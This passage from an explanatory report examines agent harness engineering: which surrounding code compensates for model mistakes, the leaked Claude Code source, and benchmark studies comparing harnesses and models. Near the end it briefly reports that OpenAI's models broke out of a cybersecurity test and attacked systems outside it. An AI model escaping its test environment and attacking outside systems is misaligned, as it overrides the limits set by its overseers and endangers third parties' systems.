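| Part | Needed with a flawless model? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials | Yes | The payment service must know who is paying |
| Sandbox | Yes | Files and programs from outside may be malicious |
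| Log | Yes | The shop needs records for its accounts and for disputes |
| Retry after a lost connection | Yes | Networks fail whatever the model does |
| Repair of malformed output | No | The output would always have the right format |
| Detection of pointless repetition | No | The model would never get stuck |

OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, has a detector that checks whether the agent is stuck in a loop. According to Barbaste and colleagues, it looks for five patterns, including repeating an action that keeps producing an error and alternating between the same two steps.

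A single part can serve both purposes. A sandbox confines malicious files and also limits the damage when a model deletes the wrong folder. The shop's rule that no refund may exceed the price paid catches a model's misreading and would also catch an employee's typing error. The question therefore sorts the reasons for having a part, and nobody can tell from source code alone what percentage of a program is compensation. Still, most of the code in large agents seems to be permanent. Barbaste and colleagues found that about three-fifths of the non-test source code in OpenCode, another open-source coding agent, consists of terminal, web and desktop interfaces and code that lets other programs connect.

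Memory is harder to classify. Models retain nothing between calls, so the shop will always have to store what customers have told it. Shortening a long conversation deals with the model's length limit rather than a mistake. Liu and colleagues give this limit as 200,000 tokens for older Claude models and a million for the Claude 4.6 series. Even a flawless model with a 200,000-token limit would need its longest conversations shortened, though a far higher limit might remove that need. But if the shop repeats its refund policy at the end of a long prompt because the model tends to miss it at the beginning, the repetition compensates for a mistake.

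An instruction to list all the steps before acting compensates for a weakness in the model if the model would otherwise forget one. Claude Code also has a mode in which the model writes a plan and waits for the user to approve it, which can be useful even with a flawless model because the user may not have said which of several acceptable results they want. The customer with the coffee machine might prefer a new tank to a refund, and the model can only find out by asking her.

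Approval gates are the most debatable case. The shop may want an employee to approve large refunds because the model misjudges some complaints. It may also want someone to call customers who might be lying, and a named person to take responsibility for large payments. A better model would misjudge fewer complaints, but the other two reasons would remain. The shop might then raise the approval limit from $200 to $500 and keep the gate.

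Anthropic's data on Claude Code, which Liu and colleagues cite, show users similarly loosening their approval requirements. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the program act without approval about 20% of the time, and those with around 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. The figures don't show whether experienced users had good reason to trust the model or had grown tired of being asked.

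### Glue code and entanglement

In 2015, long before language models became popular, D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described the amount of code around learned models in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Technical debt is the extra work that a quick solution causes later. The paper's best-known diagram shows the machine-learning code as a small box among much larger ones for jobs such as collecting data, checking it, serving predictions and monitoring the results.

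"Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems" (2015) says that a mature system might contain at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% glue code, meaning code that gets data into and out of general-purpose packages. The percentages are illustrative and did not come from a survey. The paper argues that glue code ties a system to the peculiarities of one package, which makes it harder to try another. It recommends putting a common interface between the package and the rest of the system.

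Agents have the same problem with suppliers of language models. Some models require the agent to send back their earlier reasoning with each call, in a signed form that other suppliers' models may not accept. Joshi notes that if an agent changes models mid-conversation, the new supplier may reject the call unless the agent first removes the old reasoning, so the agent needs extra code that does nothing for the customer.

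The 5% figure applies less well to companies that rent a language model, because they may have no machine-learning code at all. In 2015, companies typically trained their own models, and the small box in the diagram represented the code for doing so.

Sculley and colleagues used the word entanglement for the way a model mixes its inputs, so that changing one affects the use of all the others. They called this the CACE principle, short for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose a model predicts delivery delays from two traffic reports, a and b, that nearly always agree. Training might settle on

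predicted delay = 0.5a + 0.5b

If report b breaks and shows zero, the prediction falls by half, even though a has not changed. If the company then retrains the model without b, the weight of a rises from 0.5 to 1. No one could have chosen the right weight for a without knowing what would happen to b.

The paper also warned about correction cascades, in which a second model learns to correct the output of the first. If the first model's delay predictions are 10 minutes too low, the second learns to add 10 minutes. When someone later fixes the first model, the second still adds 10 minutes, which makes the final predictions too high. The team may therefore decide to leave the first model as it is.

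Prompt patches can cause a similar problem. Suppose the refund model offers too little for late deliveries, and the shop adds "Be generous" to the system prompt. If the next version of the model makes fair offers without that line, the line will make it offer too much. The shop can't see this by reading the prompt, which hasn't changed. Training can also tie a model to its scaffolding. Gertler and colleagues observe that companies train models with particular harnesses, and they recommend recording which model ran in which harness.

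Entanglement is weaker in the conventional code. A new approval limit affects only refunds between the old limit and the new one, but it can also affect the model's output once the code sends the model a message that one of those refunds is waiting for approval.

### How harness engineering got its name

Developers built agents for years without an agreed name for this work. According to Barbaste and colleagues, the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto used the term "harness engineering" in passing in February 2026. Trivedy then defined it in articles for LangChain, which makes software libraries for building agents, and popularised the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". A guide by Böckeler followed in April and one from O'Reilly in June. Researchers also took up the term, and some began to automate the work with programs that revise a harness and keep the changes that help.

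None of the eleven agents that Barbaste and colleagues examined uses LangChain's libraries to run. The agents' developers wrote their own loops. LangChain has since released its own harness.

In an early example of the practice, Lopopolo's team at OpenAI built an internal product of about a million lines without writing any of the code by hand. Gertler and colleagues report that the work went slowly at first because the agent lacked the tools and structure it needed. The engineers' job was largely to supply them. The practice is also changing quickly. Barbaste and colleagues compared versions of eight agents from April and July 2026 and found that developers were moving rules about behaviour out of the prompts and into configuration, where the program can read them as settings.

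People disagree about what a harness includes. Barbaste and colleagues divide it into seven subsystems, and Gertler and colleagues into eight components. Some writers reserve "scaffold" for what developers assemble before a run, such as the system prompt and the list of tools, and "harness" for the program that runs it. Gertler and colleagues reject this division because agents reassemble much of that material while they run. *Code as Agent Harness* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) separates the code that developers supply from code that the agent writes for itself during a task, such as a temporary test. The similar term "evaluation harness" refers to a program that tests agents.

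### The exposed source of Claude Code

Claude Code shows how large scaffolding can become. In March 2026, Anthropic published version 2.1.88 with a source map, a file that links the compressed program users download to the original source. *Claude Code Source Leak* (Vaughan, 2026) explains that the file pointed to an archive anyone could open without logging in. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release and denied there had been a security breach.

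Vaughan counts 163,318 lines in this version, while the usual figure is about 512,000. Line counts depend heavily on what people include, and Barbaste and colleagues warn that theirs show only the order of magnitude.

Liu and colleagues describe the central loop as a simple one that calls the model, runs the tools it requests and repeats. The file that contains it, query.ts, has 1,729 lines, according to *What Claude Code's Leaked Source Actually Teaches Us About Building AI Agents*, whose author had Claude read the source and then checked Claude's claims against the code. That is about 0.3% of the 512,000 lines. Much of the rest supports up to 54 built-in tools, seven permission modes, stored sessions and 27 kinds of event at which a user's own scripts can run.

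Liu and colleagues also repeat an estimate from other readers of the source that 1.6% of the code, or roughly 8,000 lines, is "AI decision logic" and the rest is operational infrastructure. The estimate is weak evidence because it depends on where someone draws the line between deciding and operating. Ozaki, in *claude code design space*, adds that it measures lines and not value, since the same harness would fail with a weaker model. It also doesn't show how much of the code compensates for the model's mistakes, because tools, interfaces and stored sessions would be necessary even with a flawless model.

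### Marcus's argument for symbolic AI

The leak revived an old dispute over whether neural networks need help from symbolic AI, in which programs apply explicit rules to symbols. A medical program of this type might contain the rule "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, consider meningitis". A system that combines such rules with neural networks is called neurosymbolic. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for decades that neural networks need this help, and in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* he claims that Claude Code's source code proves him right.

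He begins with his title's claim that Claude Code is the biggest advance in AI since the large language model. He gives no measurements to support this, but his argument doesn't really need the claim, because a more modest product could also show that symbolic AI is useful.

He then argues that Claude Code is not a pure language model, because it has at its centre a "3,167 line kernel called print.ts". Claude Code does contain a great deal of conventional code, but this file isn't its centre. According to Anthropic's documentation, the `--print` option runs the program non-interactively, for instance when another program starts it with a single instruction. *Inside Claude Code*, a programmer's map of the source, traces that option to print.ts and shows that ordinary interactive sessions take a different route. Liu and colleagues, and 0xlumos in *Inside Claude Code's Source Code*, describe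 the loop in query.ts that both kinds of session share.

Marcus's figures match those in the Tech Trenches article, which gives 3,167 lines as the length of one function in print.ts. The function has 486 branch points and 12 levels of nesting, and the article presents it as an example of terrible engineering. Marcus agrees in a footnote that the symbolic part of the program is "a mess".

According to Marcus, print.ts does pattern matching, and Anthropic wrote it this way because language models are too erratic to trust with patterns that must be right. The pattern matching that Tech Trenches describes is in a different file. It searches the user's messages for signs of frustration, such as swear words and "horrible". Its defenders say it is faster and cheaper than a model call, which is a different reason from Marcus's. The long function in print.ts runs the agent, responds when the user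 interrupts it, logs in to Amazon's cloud service and loads plugins, among other things, according to a programmer's list that Tech Trenches took from the discussion site Hacker News. Most of these jobs would be needed even if language models never made mistakes.

The dispute then depends on what counts as symbolic AI. Marcus includes any large set of if-then conditions inside a deterministic loop, and says that when a model calls code, symbolic AI is doing part of the work. A speaker at a World Science Festival discussion used the term just as broadly, calling the harness "really symbolic AI" and mentioning loops, conditionals and Python interpreters. In this broad sense, Marcus is right about Claude Code, but the refund assistant's four-line approval rule is also symbolic AI, and so is part of almost every AI product. One reader replied to Marcus that OpenAI was already checking GPT-3's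 text with simple string matching.

In a narrower sense, symbolic AI means rules that contain knowledge about the problem, like the rule about meningitis. AlphaGeometry, another of Marcus's examples, fits because part of it uses the rules of geometry to derive new facts about a diagram. A line of code that stops Claude Code when the user presses a key contains no knowledge about how to repair the user's software. Liu and colleagues found that Claude Code leaves the reasoning about such repairs to the model and, unlike some other agents, has no explicit planning graph to direct the model.

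Marcus finally claims that Claude Code is better because it is neurosymbolic, not because of scaling (training larger models with more data and computing power), and concludes that investors should reconsider where they put their money. The source code can't establish the cause, because it shows what Anthropic built but not how well the same model would have done with less code around it. Mini-SWE-Agent, whose harness is about 100 lines, is a reason to doubt his explanation. Separating the two causes requires testing the same model with different code, and different models with the same code.

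## Whether surrounding code improves results, and for how long

Researchers measure what surrounding code contributes by keeping the model fixed, changing the code and comparing the scores. The online shop could run its refund assistant twice on 500 old complaints for which staff have agreed on the right refund. The second run would add code that makes the model reread the policy before it proposes an amount. If the assistant got 400 right the first time and 430 the second, the new code would appear to have raised its accuracy from 80% to 86%.

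The rise might have other causes. Rereading the policy makes the model process more text, and the shop might have gained as much by spending the same money differently, for example by asking for three answers and taking the most common one. Gertler and colleagues mention a comparison in which a single agent built a computer game in 20 minutes for $9, but the game didn't work. The same model in a fuller harness with several agents built a working game, but it took six hours and cost $200. These figures don't show what the single agent would have achieved with $200.

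The programmer may also have written the new code after studying the 100 complaints that the assistant got wrong. That code would then work better on those complaints than on next month's, so a fair test needs complaints the programmer has not seen. Companies also train models with particular scaffolding, so a model may do badly with other code because it is unfamiliar, even if that code is just as well designed.

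Chance can produce a difference too, because models answer differently from run to run. If a model succeeds on a share p of n tasks, chance typically moves its score by about √(p(1 − p)/n), the standard error. That is 5 points for 50 successes in 100 tasks, and about 7 for the difference between two such scores. Researchers usually want a difference of at least twice the standard error, or 14 points here, before they rule out chance, though a smaller one can be enough if both versions attempt the same tasks. Gertler and colleagues cite a sixfold difference for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-Bench Mobile, where it solved one of 50 tasks (2%) in OpenCode and six (12%) in the code editor Cursor.

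### Catching actions that cannot work

Some code raises scores by catching actions that would certainly have failed. Xu, Wen and Li (2026), in *Adapting the Interface, Not the Model*, tested such code on eight kinds of agent task with fixed rules, including household chores in a text-based world, database queries and customer service for an airline. They first studied how Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model with about four billion weights, failed on a set of training tasks. Many of the failures had little to do with reasoning. For example, the model wrote a tool request as ordinary text, so nothing ran, or left out the quotation marks a database needs around a column name containing a space. Sometimes it repeated a useless action until it ran out of steps.

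A second model, GPT-5.5, read the records of these failures and wrote code to prevent them. The resulting harness, Life-Harness, gives clearer descriptions of the tools, supplies short procedures for common subtasks, checks every action before it runs, and intervenes when the agent repeats itself. The researchers kept a revision only if it raised accuracy on the training tasks. After six rounds they froze the code and tested it on tasks that had not been used to design it.

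| Task | Qwen3-4B-Instruct, without and with Life-Harness | Claude Opus 4.8, without and with Life-Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Household chores | 16.5% → 88.1% | 97.2% → 98.1% |
| Online shopping | 29.5% → 45.5% | 73.8% → 82.7% |
| Operating-system commands | 21.5% → 39.6% | 50.4% → 50.8% |
| Database queries | 44.0% → 65.0% | 71.7% → 74.3% |
| Airline customer service | 35.0% → 60.0% | 80.0% → 82.8% |
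| Retail customer service | 48.0% → 63.0% | 72.5% → 84.2% |
| Telecoms customer service | 25.8% → 90.0% | 93.4% → 96.8% |

The code also helped models other than the one whose failures had shaped it. In tests of 18 open models on all eight kinds of task, it raised accuracy in 132 of the 144 combinations of model and task. The gains for leading models were much smaller, averaging 3.5 points for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Opus 4.8 rarely failed at household chores, so the code had little to correct there. In retail customer service, however, Opus 4.8 gained almost 12 points, while GPT-5.5 gained nothing.

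Xu and colleagues also compared this kind of code patch with a weight patch. A company had trained xLAM-2-32B to use tools in situations similar to the customer-service tasks. On the airline and retail tasks, the version without this training but with Life-Harness beat the trained version alone by 7.5 points. Adding Life-Harness to the trained version improved its results further.

The parts of the harness depended heavily on one another. When the researchers removed the part that detects repetition, Qwen's score on household chores fell by 86.5%, to about 12% of tasks, which is lower than its 16.5% with no harness. Adding code can also make results worse. Meta-Harness, a rival method that automatically searches for better harness code, lowered Qwen's airline score from 35.0% to 11.7% when Xu and colleagues ran it with the same number of rounds and training tasks.

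### Three ways to edit a file

Even the format of a single tool can make a large difference. OpenAI's Codex requires the model to edit files by writing patches in OpenAI's own strict format, while Claude Code requires it to copy out the old text exactly, including every space, and then give the replacement. A model may work out the right fix for a bug and still fail because it gets a space wrong.

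Can Bölük, a security researcher who writes as _can1357, compared these two formats with one of his own in *I Improved 15 LLMs at Coding in One Afternoon*. His format gives every line a short tag calculated from its contents, so the model might see the shop's approval rule like this:

```
1:a3|if refund > 200:
2:f1|    send_to_employee(order, refund)
```

The model can then replace line `2:f1` without copying its old text. If the line has changed since the model read the file, the tag should no longer match, and the code will reject the edit.

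Bölük put small bugs, such as a swapped operator or a deleted condition, into files from React, a library for building web pages. He described each bug in plain English and checked whether the model restored the original file. Sixteen models attempted 180 of these tasks three times with each format. OpenAI's format did worst for nearly every model, and the tags matched or beat exact copying for most. Grok Code Fast 1, a model from xAI, rose from 6.7% to 68.3%. Gemini 3 Flash rose 5 points to 78.3%.

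Bölük was testing his own invention, and the scoring counts a different but correct fix as a failure. Extra computation can't explain the gains, though, since the models often used less. Grok 4 Fast produced 61% less output because it no longer kept retrying failed edits. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gain for Grok Code Fast 1, because it was so large. The model's low score with OpenAI's format measured its ability to write that format more than its ability to repair code.

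### LangChain's gain on Terminal-Bench

The best-known claim for harness engineering is harder to judge. Trivedy (2026) reports in *Improving Deep Agents with harness engineering* that LangChain raised its coding agent's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 from 52.8% to 66.5% without changing the model, GPT-5.2-Codex. The benchmark has 89 tasks in areas such as debugging, machine learning and biology. The agent's most common failure was to write a solution, reread it, decide it looked right and stop.

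The team added instructions to plan, build, test and fix. It also wrote code that intercepts the agent when it tries to finish and reminds it to check its work against the task. Other code lists the available files and tools at the start, warns the agent when time is short, and suggests a new approach after many edits to the same file.

The LangChain team studied failed runs on Terminal-Bench, changed the harness and ran Terminal-Bench again. Trivedy mentions no held-out tasks, and LangChain sells tools for this kind of work. Some of the changes suit this benchmark specifically. The team told the agent in its prompt that automated tests would check its work, and added warnings about time, which matter much less in ordinary programming because it seldom has a strict limit. The gain is about 12 of the 89 tasks, and nobody knows how much of it would carry over to new ones.

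The amount of computation also had a large effect. When the model used its highest reasoning setting throughout, it often ran out of time and scored 53.9%. At the next setting down, it scored 63.6%. It reached the final 66.5% by using the highest setting for planning and checking and the lower one in between. Changing the reasoning setting therefore moved the score by up to 12.6 points, nearly as much as the reported gain.

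Trivedy also tried Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version of the harness, where it scored 59.6%. He attributes that score to the team not having tuned the harness for Claude.

### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games with no instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports two best scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The games were the same, but different code connected the model to them.

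ARC Prize's standard harness works the same way for every company's models. It gives the model all the information it needs to solve a game, but the model's reasoning carries over from one move to the next only if the model writes it in its notes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations, a process OpenAI calls compaction.

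| Reasoning setting | Score, standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,166 | $21,298 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,791 | $23,457 |

Astra scored higher with the adapter and no reasoning than with the standard harness and the most reasoning. The adapter runs were also cheaper, so higher spending can't explain the improvement. In the cases that both harnesses solved, the adapter runs used 49% fewer tokens and took less than a third of the time.

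OpenAI had already looked into the cause with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol could see its past moves and brief notes but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised long conversations, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. The score compares the number of actions with a human baseline, and OpenAI estimates that an average human tester scored 48%.

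OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and also retains reasoning in ChatGPT and Codex, so the adapter's advantage may come largely from removing a mismatch with training. ARC Prize now publishes both results, because the standard harness compares models under the same conditions and the adapter comes closer to what an OpenAI customer would get.

Both the new model and the code around it made a very large difference to Astra's score. In the standard harness, changing the model from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra raised the score from 7.8% to 62.7%, and Astra reached 99.9% with a different harness. News reports often compare the 99.9% directly with Sol's 7.8%, implying that the model made all the difference. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness, and admits that TNW had published the same comparison without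 saying so.

### Comparisons that found no gain

Switching between well-developed coding harnesses helped much less in Cuadron and Gupta (2026), *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*. BOBA uses the histories of 140 open-source Python projects to build 280 chains of 20 programming requests each. An agent works through each chain on its own earlier code, starting a new conversation for every request, and hidden tests check the finished project. On average, ten models completed 95% of requests in isolation but only 51% of chains, because later requests built on mistakes the agents had not noticed.

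For the main experiment, Cuadron and Gupta used Mini-SWE-Agent, which has a harness of about 100 lines. They then ran four of the models in three other harnesses on 58 of the chains. The table shows how many chains each model completed.

| Model | Mini-SWE-Agent | Codex | OpenHands | pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 39 | 31 | 34 | 35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32 | 28 | 32 | 23 |
| Kimi K3 | 30 | 27 | 28 | 22 |
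| GLM-5.3-Flash | 32 | 15 | 22 | 24 |

No other harness beat Mini-SWE-Agent with any model, and in five of the twelve comparisons chance is an unlikely explanation for the shortfall. Those five include all three comparisons for GLM-5.3-Flash. That model broke previously passing tests in 62% of chains in Codex, against 26% in Mini-SWE-Agent. When a model failed a chain in both Mini-SWE-Agent and another harness, it made its first mistake at the same request more than half the time, which suggests that the difficulty often lay in the request.

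Each model made only one attempt per harness, so the comparisons could have missed small effects. The seven unclear comparisons are consistent with either gains or losses, and in the most favourable one, OpenHands could have added up to 10 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. The harnesses also had different limits. Pi has no time limit on a single command, and four chains stalled for more than two hours and counted as failures.

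METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, measures a model's time horizon, the length of task in human working time that it completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares its own scaffolds with the products that Anthropic and OpenAI build for their own models. It reports that neither Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code nor GPT-5 in Codex appeared to do better than in METR's scaffolds. These were ReAct, a simple loop of actions and results, and Triframe, which consults an advisory agent before each action.

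The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that METR's results understate progress. It claims that METR's harness is "almost certainly worse" than the two products and that METR doesn't test models in them. It credits the products with much of the improvement that programmers noticed in late 2025. A reply under the post, apparently from METR, notes that METR had tested both. METR's findings are hard to reconcile with the claim that its harness is worse, although the products might have an advantage in everyday programming that doesn't appear on METR's tasks.

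### Rankings that change with the model

A harness can work very well with one model and poorly with another. In *Pairing Matters*, Zhao, Poskitt and Lo (2026) ran every combination of six harnesses and three relatively small open models on the same 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. Each figure below is the number of tasks solved.

| Harness | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3-Coder-Next | Devstral-Small |
|---|---|---|---|
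| OpenHands | 42 | 63 | 54 |
| OpenCode | 51 | 61 | 44 |
| Mini-SWE-Agent | 49 | 57 | 22 |
| SWE-agent | 51 | 22 | 31 |
| Agentless | 23 | 39 | 17 |
| AutoCodeRover | 28 | 19 | 27 |

SWE-agent tied for first place when it ran GLM but came second from last when it ran Qwen. A company that had tested it with only one of these models would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other. Getting stuck in a loop or using up the budget accounted for 95% of Qwen's failures in SWE-agent and 32% of its failures in OpenHands.

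These loops also used a lot of computation. Qwen used 87.8 million tokens per solved task in SWE-agent, compared with 9.5 million in Mini-SWE-Agent, where it solved more than twice as many tasks. Extra computation is a confound when it raises a score, but here the agent used it on loops that made no progress.

Devstral did best in OpenHands, whose developers helped create the model. It did much worse in Mini-SWE-Agent, which worked well for the other two models. Zhao and colleagues had only one result for each combination of model, harness and task, and the harnesses had different limits on steps and time. Small differences in the table therefore mean little, but each model's best and worst harnesses were 28 to 44 points apart, which is too large a gap to dismiss.

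### Why the results differ

The largest gains often come from removing an obstacle in the harness. Grok Code Fast 1 could repair many bugs but couldn't describe the repairs in OpenAI's format, and GPT-5.6 Sol lost its plans after every move. Once a harness no longer obstructs the model, switching to another may improve results very little. Mini-SWE-Agent lets a model run commands and read the results, and the leading models that Cuadron and Gupta tested seem to need little more for ordinary programming.

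Code written for one kind of task also has an advantage over general-purpose code. Life-Harness has separate rules for airline customers and databases, and LangChain adjusted its agent to the benchmark it reported. Codex, OpenHands and pi had not been adapted to Cuadron and Gupta's chains. Gertler and colleagues give an older example from CORE-Bench, where GPT-4o solved 21.5% of the hard tasks in a harness made for that test and 6.7% in AutoGPT, a general-purpose harness.

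A model's familiarity with a harness from training explains less. It fits Astra's result with the adapter and Devstral's with OpenHands, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer chains in OpenAI's own Codex than in Mini-SWE-Agent. Similarly, Osmani notes that Claude Opus 4.6 scores far lower on Terminal-Bench 2.0 in Claude Code than in a custom harness.

Surrounding code can help even the strongest models if it gives them information they could not have produced themselves. When Cuadron and Gupta told agents "verification failed" after a request that failed the hidden tests, and allowed one round of repairs, average chain completion rose from 51% to 59%. Giving the agent a fresh start without the message did not help. Naming the failed tests worked better than the bare message, with Claude Opus 5.5 repairing 44.5% of its mistakes in one round instead of 16.8%. However, the repairs also led to more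 chains in which a request broke something that had worked before.

The agents were much worse at finding their own mistakes. Tests they wrote barely reduced the number of faulty submissions, and models asked to judge finished code were right 53% of the time. LangChain's reminders to check the work may therefore help less on tasks where the agent can't reliably tell whether it succeeded.

A harness that leaves the pass rate unchanged may still affect safety. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked systems outside it. Gertler and colleagues describe OpenAI's later preliminary experiments, in which this tendency could fall by more than 100-fold when the models ran with OpenAI's production harness and system prompt instead of its research set-up. The figure is OpenAI's own and applies to one evaluation.

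### Patches that accumulate and expire

Code and instructions that help one model may be useless to the next. Developers add them one at a time, usually after something has gone wrong. Copes's *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts* calls the prompt "a history of mistakes". Breunig's *Unpacking Claude's System Prompt* describes chatbots as collections of tools and instructions that build up through user feedback and design.

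Willison (2025) reproduced passages from Claude's May 2025 prompt that illustrate such a history. One is an instruction to number each letter when a user asks for a letter count. Models often miscount letters because they receive text as tokens. Another is an instruction to quote every condition of a familiar puzzle before answering, in case the user has changed one. Without it, a model may give the well-known solution to a puzzle that only looks the same.

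Developers don't discard their old instructions when a new model comes out. *Claude's System Prompt Changes Reveal Anthropic's Priorities* (Breunig, 2025) found that Claude 4's system prompt was nearly identical to Claude 3.7's. According to *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025), Claude Code's prompt shrank from 188 lines to 169 with the release of Sonnet 4.5, as Anthropic removed 26 lines and added 7.

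In 2026, Anthropic removed more than 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its Claude 5 models. Ashley (2026), in *Anthropic's 80% Prompt Cut Shows AI Creating Its Own Technical Debt*, reports that the company found no measurable loss on its internal coding evaluations. Most of the prompt therefore had little effect on scores in those tests. Some of the deleted lines may still have been useful, because a coding test might miss a change in tone or a rare mistake.

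Some of the old prompt material may have done harm. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, Anthropic's Shihipar says that examples now "tend to constrain" the model because it can think of better approaches than the ones they show. An instruction such as the shop's "Be generous" can also overcorrect once the model no longer has the fault it was meant to fix.

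According to Shihipar, early models needed short prompts with many examples and restrictions, prompts then grew as models became better at understanding them, and now they are shrinking again. Since prompts grew partly because models could follow longer ones, a prompt's length is a poor measure of how many model weaknesses it compensates for.

Removing patches is harder than adding them. When the shop adds a sentence about jackets, it can see whether the bad refunds stop, but when it deletes one, the best result is that nothing changes. If the prompt has 30 corrective sentences, testing the deletion of each one on 500 complaints takes 15,000 runs of the assistant. Those runs would still miss pairs of sentences that are safe to remove separately but not together. The shop can't test every combination, because there are 2³⁰, or more than a billion. It may be less work to cut most of the prompt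 at once, as Anthropic did, and restore whatever proves necessary.

Customers face the same work. Many keep their own instruction files for Claude Code, and Anthropic has released a command that helps them find what they can simplify. Ashley argues that much of the burden falls on customers, who have to rebuild their prompts and memory files release after release.

The blog post *Harness Engineering: Build More or Build Less?* reports that Manus, a general-purpose agent, was rewritten five times in six months and that its biggest gains came from removing structure. Trivedy describes LangChain's loop detector as a workaround for current models' weaknesses and expects it to become unnecessary as models improve.

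A patch stays useful until the developer switches to a model that doesn't need it, which may be long after such a model exists. Companies with confidential code often run small models on their own computers, and these still make mistakes that larger models no longer make. The parts of Life-Harness that add almost nothing to Opus 4.8 can still greatly improve the results of a model with four billion weights.

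### Sutton's bitter lesson

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, gave a general reason to expect such patches to become obsolete. He argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use growing computing power eventually outperform others. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, researchers first built their own understanding of the problem into their programs. This helped in the short run, but progress levelled off, and methods based on search or learning overtook these programs as computers became faster.

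By this argument, an instruction to plan in four stages, or code that forces a model through them, contains a developer's idea of how to do the scaffolded task. It helps while the model would do worse on its own. As training improves, the model learns better methods, and the fixed procedure starts to limit its performance. Developers who have spent months perfecting the procedure may be slower than others to notice this.

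Zhao and colleagues' results offer some support. Agentless takes a model through fixed stages of finding a fault and writing a repair, while OpenCode and OpenHands let the model choose each step. Both solved more tasks than Agentless with all three models. But they also used far more computation, and the researchers had switched off the part of Agentless that tests its repairs, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to Agentless.

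The main reply is that Sutton's examples concern knowledge of how to solve a problem, which only some scaffolding contains. Parts such as credentials and logs do not compensate for a weak model. The shop's managers chose its $200 refund limit, and a model could not discover it by learning more about refunds. A model also cannot learn from training what the software around it has decided about a particular request. Copes found a passage in the prompt for Claude Opus 5 explaining that a safety check may send a user's request to Opus even though the user chose Claude Fable 5. With this passage, Opus can tell the user why a different model has answered.

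Some scaffolding also helps a model use more computation, which is what Sutton recommended. A loop that runs a program and returns its errors lets the model try again with better information. An independent test does the same, as with Cuadron and Gupta's "verification failed" message. They expect even this help to become unnecessary once agents can reliably check their own work, but none of the ten models they tested could.

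Sutton is also writing about the long run and gives no dates. A shop that needs working refunds this year can reasonably add code it expects to delete next year, provided someone later tests whether the code still helps.

Models have also begun to write some of the scaffolding themselves. In a separate experiment with ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one program to find a route, another to handle combat and a third to predict the patrols, then checked its predictions against what happened in the game. Nobody had to give Astra a strategy for mazes, but the programs still ran in a sandbox that it had not built.

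## Knowing what a model does without knowing how

Most developers know the models they use only through benchmark scores, which record what a model did on particular tasks. Functional understanding means knowing which outputs a component gives for which inputs, without knowing how it produces them. The online shop has some functional understanding of its refund assistant if it has found that the model nearly always classifies a cracked kettle as damaged goods, but often wrongly classifies a worn-out jacket as damaged.

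Complete functional understanding of a language model would amount to a table that lists the probability of each reply to every possible complaint. Nobody has such a table. The shop has seen a few thousand rows and has to guess the rest, so its understanding is only as good as its reasons for those guesses.

### Creel's three kinds of transparency

The philosopher Kathleen Creel (2020), in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, uses the word "functional" for something more demanding. Functional transparency, in her sense, is knowing which algorithm a system follows, meaning the general rules that turn its inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened in one particular run, including the data and the hardware. The shop's approval rule and its model differ on all three:

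| Kind of transparency | The $200 approval rule | The model's judgement of damage |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Refunds above $200 go to an employee | Nobody can state the rule the model follows |
| Structural | One comparison in four lines of code | Engineers with the weights can trace every multiplication, but cannot tell what most of them contribute |
| Run | The log shows the amount and the branch taken | A full record needs the model version, the exact prompt, the random choices and the hardware |

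Creel accepts that someone with the weights could trace a new image through a smaller network and predict the result. She argues that the trace still would not explain why the network classified the image correctly. People know the training algorithm because they wrote it, but they don't know the algorithm that the network learned.

A system can have one kind of transparency without the others. For example, balloons carry some telescopes so high that cosmic rays flip bits in the stored data. Even if the code is correct and easy to read, the results will be wrong for a reason that only knowledge of the particular run could reveal.

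Creel also gives an example of why scientists want to know more than a model's inputs and outputs. At the Large Hadron Collider, algorithms discard all but about 100 of the 600 million particle collisions detected each second, and physicists have considered using neural networks for some of this sorting. If a network discarded the interesting collisions, physicists would have trouble detecting the mistake from the collisions that were kept.

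### Using a library without reading it

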